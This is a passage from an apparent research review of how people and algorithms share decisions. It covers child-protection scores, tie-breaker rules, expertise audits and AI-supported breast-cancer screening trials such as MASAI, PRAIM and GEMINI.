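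The best field evidence comes from child protection. It's only a comparison case here, but the workers had a similar problem because they received more reports than they could investigate and had a score to help them choose. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review new reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The teams send an investigator in about 30% of cases.

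The algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for how likely the agency was to place them in foster care within two years. It relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection. It didn't use the new report, because the text of these reports never reached the state servers that ran the model. The teams heard the whole report read aloud, looked up the score, and then discussed what to do.

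The first time a household was reported, a random draw decided whether teams could see its scores, and the household kept that status in any later reports. The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months from November 2020. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from across the state, which the teams didn't have. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment into one index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see (p = 0.046). Injury admissions were 21% lower for these children (p = 0.07), and the share in the worst 1% of the index was 60% lower. The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the index or the worst-1% analysis. All six outcomes improved, but none significantly at the 5% level. The result is encouraging,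 but a second trial would be needed to confirm it.

Teams that saw the score chose different children to investigate, but didn't investigate more children overall or more children with high scores. Investigators found an injury on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't, and the children those teams decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards. Teams with the score also treated low-scoring Black children much more like other low-scoring children, whereas teams without it were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate them. But only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, so that estimate is rough.

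Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on whether the new report marked a change. The teams' notes fit this account. When the teams had the score, they mentioned siblings and custody more often and used more words such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

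The workers could look up nearly everything the algorithm used, though they had only minutes to do so. In principle the overlap was therefore close to complete, and the two judgements were not quite independent in the sense of the overlap formula. But the design guaranteed that the workers had important evidence the algorithm lacked, and they knew it. Their training included the example of a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse, a case they had to investigate whatever the score.

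The trial could not legally include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that children whom only the workers would have investigated would have done just as well without an investigation, which favours the algorithm. When they assumed realistic benefits from an investigation, teams with the score still did better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

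No team in the trial used an algorithm that had also processed the new report, so the experiment shows that this score helped, but not whether it helped because the report was left out. Grimon and Mills suggest that restricting the algorithm's inputs could be essential when people make the final decision. A trial comparing scores produced with and without the report would test that directly.

### Separate judgements and a tie-breaker

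A claims team often can't give its reviewers evidence that the algorithm lacks, because everything is in the same file, but it can still collect the two judgements separately. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) test a rule they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. Otherwise, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

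The researchers tested this rule on existing data, without having anyone work under it. They took ten datasets, with over 41,000 judgements on skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfakes, fake reviews and other tasks, and calculated what the rule would have produced from the answers of people working alone. They compared this with the answers of people who had seen the AI's advice. The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When the AI also explained its advice, the rule did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three were on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were barely better than chance.

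The two arrangements differ in what happens after a disagreement:

| | Person who sees the AI's advice | Independent tie-breaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI is right: final answer follows it | 34% | 71% |
| AI is wrong: final answer rejects it | 80% | 47% |

People who see the AI's advice after answering mostly keep their first answer, whether or not the AI is right. Tie-breakers, who decide when the first person and the AI disagree, have no first answer to defend, so they side with a correct AI twice as often. But they also side with a wrong AI more than half the time, even though the first person got these cases right. Hiding the AI's answer stops people from copying it, but a misleading case can still lead both the person and the AI to the wrong answer.

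The tree's advantage over advice therefore depends on the AI being right fairly often. The tree scored 10.4 points higher than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points lower when the AI was wrong. The AI's accuracy averaged 77% in these datasets. If those differences stayed the same size, the tree's advantage would disappear once accuracy fell to about 53%.

The comparison also favours the tree because the tree uses more people. Between 20% and 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker, while the advice arrangement never had a second person. Some of the 4.45 points may come from this extra labour. A fairer test would also give the advised reviewer a colleague to consult on disagreements.

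A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), gives the tree's accuracy when all errors are independent. If each person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m:

Accuracy = h² + 2hm(1 − h)

When each person is right 75% of the time and the machine is right 80% of the time, the tree is right 86% of the time. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the tree is no more accurate than the machine alone, because the two people overrule it wrongly as often as they correct it.

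The results were less impressive with real errors, which aren't independent. Across six datasets, the tree beat a majority vote of three people by 2 to 10 points, with 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But the machine alone beat the tree in all six, so an organisation that wanted only accuracy would have done better to automate these decisions. The tree makes more sense for an organisation that has to keep people involved and wants to lose as little accuracy as possible.

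### Who makes the final decision

Berger and colleagues say that a human always approves the final decision under the tree, which is true in the sense that at least one person independently chose the answer. But the first reviewer can't override the machine. They give an opinion without knowing whether it will stand, because it becomes final only if the machine's answer matches. Otherwise a colleague breaks the tie, and that decision is always final.

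The machine's threshold also changes how much each person's vote counts relative to the other's. If the threshold is so low that the machine flags every case, both people must call a case harmless to clear it. The organisation acts only when both call a case harmful if the threshold is so high that the machine flags nothing. Reviewers in this design never see a score, and they could follow the same procedure in both situations without knowing how much their vote counted.

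Other rules use a formula instead of a tie-breaker. *L2CU* (2026) trains a decision model on how a person's errors and an AI's errors occur together, and the model's answer is sometimes right when both are wrong. This may improve accuracy, but the final answer can be one that no person gave. The reviewer's judgement is then an input to the decision, so calling it "final" would be misleading.

Formulas that choose between the two answers have also had limited success in practice. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people voting were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 78.0%, because the people were right and the model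 wrong on 12.7% of all items.

The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human-AI pairings. Even when they used the rule that did best on the test data for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than relying on the better of the human and the AI. The people had useful information, but the confidence scores weren't a good enough guide to when to use it.

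### Asking people about part of a case

Instead of asking a person to judge a whole case, an organisation could ask only about the parts that the algorithm handles badly. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, work out which parts those are. An AI scores every factor in a case, and people then judge a few of them. In the simplest version of their model, the value of asking about a factor is:

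Value = (relevance to the outcome)² × variation in human judgement that the AI's scores can't predict

The second term is the important one. If an AI always rates clarity two points too high, its scores are biased but still predict a person's rating, so asking a person adds nothing. If it gives nearly every case the same rating while people's ratings vary, asking a person is worthwhile. Amin and colleagues similarly value an algorithm's signal by what it adds to the reviewer's own.

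Tan and colleagues tested the method on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They used ten factors, such as originality and clarity, to predict the average score that reviewers gave each paper on a ten-point scale. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, predictions from the AI's ratings alone were off by about 0.70 points, and predictions from human judgements on all ten factors were off by 0.481. Predictions that combined the AI's ratings with human judgements on just three factors did as well, with an error of 0.475.

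The three factors were always originality, significance, and whether the evidence supports the claims. As the formula predicts, results were much worse when the chosen factors were those on which the AI and people were likely to disagree most. A fixed list of three factors worked just as well as choosing factors separately for each paper.

However, no reviewer took part. A language model extracted the "human" judgements from old reviews, and the same reviews supplied the scores the method was meant to predict. When Tan and colleagues took the judgements from one reviewer and the target from the others, three factors still gave 89% to 95% of the benefit of all ten. They make no claim about time saved, since a reviewer has to read most of a paper to judge even one factor. A fraud investigator might save more time, because checking whether an invoice is genuine doesn't require reading the rest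 of the claim.

The method can also miss factors that are rarely relevant but very important. It never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always judge such factors, which adds one question per case, and that they fully review a random sample of cases to catch AI errors on the factors nobody checked. They also recommend that a person make the final decision with a record of which factors had no human review.

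Dividing the work can fail if the AI fills in too much. Shi and colleagues tested a method that split each task into smaller questions and was supposed to leave the uncertain ones to the person. On one set of factual questions, the AI answered 96% of them itself, so people mostly checked its answers. Across all the tasks, this kind of help raised people's accuracy slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on the items that the AI got wrong when working alone, their accuracy fell from 36% to 22%. The comparison wasn't randomised, but it suggests that the help made people much less able to correct the AI.

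### Highlighting evidence instead of recommending an outcome

An algorithm could also point reviewers to the most informative details of a case and leave the conclusion to them. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, argue that reviewers can then verify the information, because the algorithm can only show facts already in the file. Its choice of facts can still mislead them.

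Suppose a claim is equally likely to have an odd invoice, an odd address or neither. Before seeing anything, a reviewer puts the chance of an odd address at one in three. For a claim with neither problem, the algorithm truthfully shows that the invoice is normal. A naive reviewer rules out the odd invoice and now puts the chance of an odd address at one in two, which is further from the truth. A sophisticated reviewer reasons that the algorithm would have shown an odd address if there had been one.

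Guo and Spiess show that designing highlights for sophisticated readers can be computationally intractable, and that the resulting highlights can be arbitrarily bad for naive readers. They recommend designing for naive readers instead. They simulated a naive reader estimating the value and characteristics of 1,521 homes around Minneapolis from a few details. Relative to an error of 1 with no details, the best fixed list of ten details reduced the error to 0.39. Choosing ten details separately for each home reduced it to 0.16, lower than the 0.24 from showing all 43.

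But the algorithm that did so well already had each home's value, and it chose the details that brought the reader closest to that answer. A fraud model can't choose details this way because it doesn't have the right answer. The only case-specific method that didn't use the value showed each home's most unusual details, and its error was 0.46, worse than the fixed list's. This result counts against alerts that highlight whatever is unusual about a payment, although real investigators might use those details better than the simulated reader did.

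### Testing whether reviewers know anything extra

Before redesigning a system around its reviewers' knowledge, an organisation should check that they have some. Comparing their accuracy with the algorithm's won't settle this, because a reviewer can have valuable extra information and still use the rest of the evidence badly. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a more direct test:

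1. Pair up past cases that look nearly identical in the data available to the algorithm.
2. Within each pair, randomly swap the experts' decisions or leave them alone, and repeat this many times.
3. Check whether the experts' real decisions match the outcomes better than the swapped ones do.

"Auditing for Human Expertise" describes a test of whether experts use information missing from the recorded data. The test pairs cases with identical or similar recorded data and swaps the experts' predictions within each pair. If the experts know nothing beyond that data, swapping should not change the accuracy of the predictions on average. The researchers applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They found strong evidence that the doctors used information missing from a standard risk score, even though the score was arguably more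 accurate than the doctors.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) extends the idea to groups of cases that none of a set of algorithms can tell apart. It compares three radiologists with eight leading algorithms for detecting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists did no better than the algorithms overall. But among the 148 X-rays that all eight algorithms classified as showing a collapsed lung, the radiologists could distinguish some of the healthy patients from the sick ones. Like the algorithms, the radiologists had only the X-rays, so people can add information even when they judge from the same evidence.

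The published rates imply that 106 of these 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 didn't. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but wrongly cleared 17 of the 106, so letting that radiologist overrule the algorithms would have fixed 18 errors and created 17. When the radiologist disagreed with the algorithms, the chance of a collapsed lung was about 50%, compared with 79% when they agreed. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to order another test, but not to let either judgement settle the case.

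The correct answers came from a majority vote of five other radiologists. Some of the apparent extra information could therefore reflect a way of reading X-rays that radiologists share, and a biopsy or a later scan might not confirm those readings.

### Training the algorithm on what reviewers miss

If developers know the reviewers' strengths, they can train the algorithm to cover their weaknesses. Byun and Wilder (2026) give theoretical support for this in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, showing that when an AI's errors are negatively correlated with a person's, so that each tends to be right where the other is wrong, a decision maker can combine their judgements in ways that guarantee an improvement.

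Whether this helps depends on how the two judgements fit together. Suppose reviewers working alone would catch 70 of every 100 frauds. Model A catches 80 frauds, 66 of which the reviewers would also catch. Model B catches only 50, but 24 of those are frauds that the reviewers would miss:

| Frauds caught out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 80 | 50 |
| Either the model or the reviewer can stop a claim | 84 | 94 |
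| Reviewer sees only flagged claims and must confirm them | 66 | 26 |

Model B is the better choice if reviewers check every claim and either the model or a reviewer can stop one. It would work badly in the usual fraud queue because it would send reviewers the frauds they are bad at recognising, and they would clear nearly half of them. A team that trains its model this way also has to change who can stop a claim, or at least show reviewers what they are likely to overlook.

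### What independence costs

Complementary training can also make an algorithm weaker when it works alone, as it did with Model B, and so can restricting its inputs. This matters little where a person must decide every case, but a lot where the system automatically blocks the cases it is most confident about, because those decisions depend on the algorithm alone. An organisation that automates only some decisions could use a full model for those and give its reviewers a restricted one.

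Independent review is also slower. Amarasinghe's fraud analysts took 79 seconds per payment without a score. If a fifth to a half of payments needed a tie-breaker, as in Berger's datasets, the average would rise to roughly 95 to 118 seconds, about twice what one analyst with a score needed. Berger and colleagues suggest having junior staff make the first judgement and senior staff break ties, which would reserve the more expensive senior time for disputed cases.

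In a fraud queue, a reviewer who sees only flagged payments knows the algorithm flagged each one, even if the score is hidden. To make the first judgement independent, the team would also have to mix in some unflagged payments. This adds work but can also serve as an audit of the payments the algorithm passed.

A model that learns from reviewers' decisions, as Meta's does, also learns their mistakes, so training can bring the overlap back even if reviewers never see a score. The Colorado algorithm had a milder form of this problem because it predicted foster care placements, which child protection agencies decide. Training on outcomes that the reviewers don't control, such as confirmed chargebacks, would reduce the problem where such outcomes exist.

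Reviewers may also learn to imitate the algorithm. Under the tree, a first reviewer whose answers often go to a tie-breaker might look unreliable to a manager, and the easiest way to avoid that is to guess the algorithm's answer. Berger's data can't show whether this would happen, because the participants had no reason to match the AI. In Colorado, the benefit was about the same size in each of the first three quarters of the trial, and at the end supervisors still correctly described the score as a summary of history, but those teams weren't trying to agree with anything either.

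An organisation could check for imitation by comparing reviewers' blind judgements with the algorithm's scores over time. If agreement rises but accuracy doesn't, the reviewers are probably learning to predict the scores. Repeating the swapping test every year would show whether their judgements still add information to the scores.

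## Trials and live programmes in clinical triage

Breast screening provides the best evidence of what happens when an algorithm sorts real patients and a person still makes the final decision. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. This finds more cancers than a single reading but takes twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. An algorithm can help by selecting which images need two readers, marking suspicious areas, or both.

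### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a trial in Sweden, tested both uses together. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in the trial's 2023 safety report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

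A commercial system called Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists read the image without the marks before switching them on. The system flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

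The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. The double reading in the control group wasn't fully independent, because in this region the second radiologist can see the first one's conclusion.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results after two years of follow-up.

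| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% CI 9% to 51%), with only seven more false alarms. The drop in readings follows almost directly from the rule for assigning readers, which gave an examination two readers if it scored 10 and one otherwise. Only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, so nearly every woman had one reader instead of two.

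Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would never have caused harm, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. That risk is greatest for low-grade in situ cancers, and the AI group had no more of these than the control group.

### Interval cancers and non-inferiority

A screening method can find more cancers without benefiting patients, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't detect and that were diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a reduction of 12%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase,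 so the trial doesn't establish that AI prevents interval cancers.

The trial was designed to answer the easier question of non-inferiority, which is whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account the reading work that AI would save. The upper limit of the confidence interval was 18% more, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed.

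A 20% margin would mean about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. Whether halving the work justifies that increase depends on how short of radiologists a country is. A programme with plenty of them could reasonably have asked for a stricter margin.

The press release, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), overstated the 12% reduction by reporting it as an established effect. The AI group had fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance, and Gommers and colleagues report it only descriptively.

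The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but extra detections can raise sensitivity even when interval cancers do not fall. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Without that reduction, the extra detections would still have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 78.4%.

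Many of the other 65 were probably cancers that the next screening round would have found, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others may have been harmless. The next round should help to separate these explanations, because radiologists should find fewer cancers among the same women if AI mostly brought diagnoses forward.

### What the radiologists contributed

The safety report breaks down the first 39,996 women in the AI group by risk score:

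| Risk score | Readers | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 to 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10, but not extra high risk | Two | 2,385 | 72 | 33 |
| 10, extra high risk | Two | 490 | 136 | 4 |

The algorithm sorted the examinations very well. The extra-high-risk group made up 1.2% of examinations and contained 56% of the cancers found. But the radiologists recalled only 189 of the 490 women in this group, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Of the women they recalled, 72% had cancer. If they had recalled the whole group, the known share would have been 28%. Some of the 301 women they cleared may have had cancers that appeared later, so this comparison could slightly overstate the radiologists' accuracy.

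Radiologists added very little on low-scoring examinations, finding six cancers among the 30,464 that scored 1 to 7. Lång and colleagues assume a speed of 50 examinations an hour, which works out to about 100 hours of reading for each cancer found. These examinations accounted for roughly two-thirds of the reading in the AI group.

Lång and colleagues justify having a person read every image by arguing that leaving the decision to radiologists keeps false alarms down and meets established medical and legal requirements. They add that the legal and ethical position of AI as a sole reader is uncertain. The table supports the argument about false alarms for high scores. For low scores, the case for a human reader depends mainly on the law and on whether a programme is willing to miss about six cancers in 40,000 women that a radiologist would have found.

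### A German programme where radiologists chose when to use AI

PRAIM was more than four times the size of MASAI, but it was observational. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each radiologist could choose whether to use AI-supported software.

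The AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal, and radiologists could see this tag in their worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it had a "safety net". The radiologist first read the image without further help. If they judged it normal, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. The alert therefore couldn't influence their first judgement.

Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one diagnosis for every 11 alerts seen. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

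Across the study, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% CI 5.7% to 30.8%), with slightly fewer recalls. But the two groups had different kinds of cases. Some radiologists used the AI software for images tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI software initially couldn't enlarge all four breast views at once. As a result, too many of the suspicious images ended up in the control group.

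The researchers learned about this during data collection and changed their analysis. They reweighted the data to balance the groups on which radiologists read the images and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. This made a big difference:

| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
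| Recalls per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Without the adjustment, the AI group had clearly more recalls. The claim that AI found more cancers without extra recalls therefore depends on the statistical model. The model did well when the researchers tested it on simulated data and with a placebo analysis, but those tests can't rule out that radiologists chose when to use AI for reasons nobody recorded.

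Other live programmes report similar gains with similar weaknesses. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 with AI, while recalls fell by about a fifth and workload by a third. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes between the two periods could have contributed.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) pooled five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, and found a 22% increase in detection. Ciurescu and colleagues point out that this estimate is more precise than the pooled result of the randomised and paired trials but also more optimistic, as would be expected from confounding. MASAI should therefore count for more than PRAIM, despite being much smaller.

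PRAIM is more useful for showing what happened within the AI group. Among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, radiologists recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, so about 99% of those recalls were false alarms. In a simulation where nobody read the images tagged as normal, detection was 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6% higher, and recalls were 15% lower. Like MASAI's results, these indicate that a human reader adds little when the algorithm is confident that nothing is wrong.

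### A Scottish study with four thresholds

A randomised trial can usually test only one or two ways of using an algorithm. The GEMINI study in Aberdeen, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), compared 17 by combining live use with simulation. All 10,889 women received the usual double reading, and the radiologists did not see the AI's results. If the AI recommended a recall and the radiologists didn't, two or three senior readers reviewed the image with the suspicious areas marked.

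The senior readers reviewed 1,345 images this way and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. The usual double reading had found 106 cancers. Four of the 11 extra cases had already gone to arbitration, where another reader settles a disagreement, without leading to a recall.

When the senior readers dismissed an AI recommendation, more than half the time it was because earlier mammograms showed no notable change. The AI didn't use earlier mammograms, which gave the readers an advantage. That advantage may not last, because the system in PRAIM already uses earlier images when they are available. Most reviews were short, with 63% taking no more than 30 seconds.

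The researchers also stored the AI's opinion on every woman at four thresholds, which let them calculate what other arrangements would have done. These are five of the 17, compared with the usual double reading:

| Role of the AI | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra check after double reading (live) | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| The same check at a stricter threshold | +9.4% | +9.3% | +4% |
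| Replaces the second reader if it and the first reader both clear the image | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | −0.9% | −5.8% | −44% |
| Extra check, and replaces the second reader on images both clear | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

The last row shows the arrangement the researchers had chosen in advance as their main one. Its 31% saving applies if one person does the extra check. With three people, it would be 19%.

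Only the first row describes what happened. The others depend on the assumptions that radiologists would read the same way if they knew the AI might be the only other reader, and that a lighter workload wouldn't change how well they read. The AI also couldn't process about a tenth of the examinations it received, so the gains across everyone screened would be smaller. GEMINI is good evidence of how the trade-offs change with a programme's settings, but weaker evidence of how people would behave under each arrangement.

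### How thresholds and disagreements change the results

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies, most of them simulations on past data, covering about a million examinations. On average, AI changed neither the number of cancers found nor the number of recalls, but its effect on recalls varied widely between studies.

When the AI sorted examinations by risk, as in the MASAI trial, recalls fell by 11% on average, and initial readings fell by 44% to 70% in most studies. When the AI replaced one of two independent readers, initial readings fell by half, but disagreements between the AI and the remaining radiologist often created extra work. In an Australian simulation, the number of cases needing arbitration rose by 305% at one threshold and by 113% at a stricter one.

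The rule for settling disagreements also affects how many women are recalled. In one German simulation, the programme recalled every woman whom either the AI or the radiologist flagged. Recalls rose from 13.4% to as much as 25.5%, but the number of cancers found stayed the same. A consensus meeting would have removed some of those recalls but given radiologists more work.

A Danish simulation shows the effect of the threshold particularly clearly, because it tested the same software on the same women at two settings:

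| | Two radiologists | AI replaces one, threshold 9.57 | AI replaces one, threshold 9.71 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.74 | 5.53 | 5.13 |
| Women recalled | 2.70% | 3.36% | 2.71% |
| Change in arbitration | – | +78% | +38% |

For every 100,000 women, the lower threshold would find 40 more cancers and recall 650 more women, or about 16 recalls for each extra cancer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how a programme weighs a late diagnosis against the anxiety and cost of an unnecessary recall, which no accuracy statistic can determine.

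Ciurescu and colleagues call the saving in workload "a configuration parameter, not a property of the technology". A threshold that works well in one place can fail in another, or in the same place a year later. In a UK programme they describe, the vendor's preset threshold led to a recall rate of 48.3%. Local calibration brought this down to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography machines.

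The threshold is therefore a policy decision that a programme could disclose and debate. In MASAI, the researchers could also have sent mammograms scored 8 or 9 to two radiologists. Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, a little under a tenth of the usual Swedish total. If a second reader had added a tenth to the 30 cancers found at those scores, the programme would have found three more cancers with 6,351 more readings. Alternatively, it could have had no one read mammograms scored 1 to 7, which would have avoided 30,464 readings and missed six cancers.

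Patients, radiologists and health ministries can argue about these options only if the programme publishes the threshold together with the numbers of cancers and recalls on either side of it. Publishing a threshold can help people evade fraud detection, but a woman can't change her mammogram to get a lower score. The programme would need to update the figures whenever the software or the machines changed. In GEMINI, a clinician told each woman recalled because of the AI that the AI had found an area needing a closer look. That explains her own result, but she would need the programme's figures to judge whether its threshold is sensible.

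### Why the results are better than those of the reader experiments

In the experiments with experts, radiologists did no better on average with an algorithm's predictions, and wrong advice misled many of them. MASAI's results look much better, partly because the trial tested something different. It compared two ways of organising a screening programme, so it can show that the new one works without showing that any individual radiologist read mammograms better with AI.

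MASAI also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it can't show complementarity. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, did measure the AI alone, which found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% CI 0.93 to 1.04), according to Ciurescu and colleagues. The algorithm may therefore account for much of the combination's cancer detection, while radiologists mainly prevent false alarms.

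The biggest practical difference is probably that the AI in these programmes directs radiologists' attention as well as giving advice. In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for images tagged as normal, 30 seconds for images without a tag and 99 seconds for safety-net cases. MASAI kept two readers for images that scored 10, where one in 14 women had cancer, and dropped the second reading where it was least likely to matter. A radiologist who is bad at combining a probability with their own judgement can still benefit, because they can spend longer on the right images without having to combine the two.

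MASAI's designers also wanted the score to influence radiologists. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on images they knew were low risk and to miss fewer cancers on images they knew were high risk. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". The fact-checking researchers calculated that a similar measure, telling reviewers what share of their cases are positive, would help. However, MASAI's researchers didn't run the AI on the control group's images, so the published results don't show whether the score changed how radiologists read low-risk or high-risk images.

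Wrong advice was also much rarer than in the experiments, where researchers often planted errors in a quarter or more of the cases. A radiologist who trusted a MASAI score of 1 to 7 would seldom have been misled. The trial's good average results therefore don't show that radiologists were better at spotting the AI's mistakes than participants in the experiments. The averages could have been good even if radiologists had accepted the few low scores that were wrong.

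Radiologists in MASAI could learn from experience too, because they found out which of the women they recalled had cancer, but they heard much less about cancers among the women they had cleared. The increase in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have got used to the system and come to trust it more, but chance could also explain the difference.

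### An early-warning score on hospital wards

*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of CONCERN, an early-warning score meant to help hospital staff decide which patients need urgent attention. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays across 74 units in two US health systems. Half of the units received the score and half continued as usual.

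Most early-warning scores rely on measurements such as blood pressure. CONCERN instead uses patterns in nurses' record-keeping, because nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check on them more often and write more notes. The algorithm turns these patterns into a risk score that the whole care team can see.

Patients in units with the score had a 36% lower risk of death at any given time during their stay (95% CI 22% to 47%), and their stays were about a tenth shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%. This could mean that staff acted sooner, although we can't tell from the trial whether this is why fewer patients died. A 36% reduction is remarkably large for a warning score, so it would be good to see another trial before relying on it.

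How much of the algorithm's evidence the reviewer already has depends on who the reviewer is. The score may add little for the nurse whose notes produced it, and a nurse who took it as independent confirmation of their own worry would be counting the same evidence twice. But it gives a doctor who hasn't seen the patient for hours information that would otherwise have stayed with the nurse.

### Clinicians' skills after routine use

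All of these arrangements rely on people who can still judge a case without help. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that this ability declines. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Once the tool was in place, the doctors used it in some colonoscopies but not in others.

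In the three months before the AI tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous polyp, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies done without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). One possible explanation is that doctors who are used to the computer pointing out polyps search less carefully when it's switched off.

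But this was an observational study, and other things changed too. The doctors did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so they may have been more rushed. In the second period, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies done with AI, a lower rate than without AI in the first period. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, the AI-assisted rate should probably have been higher. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though it may be long enough to change a habit.

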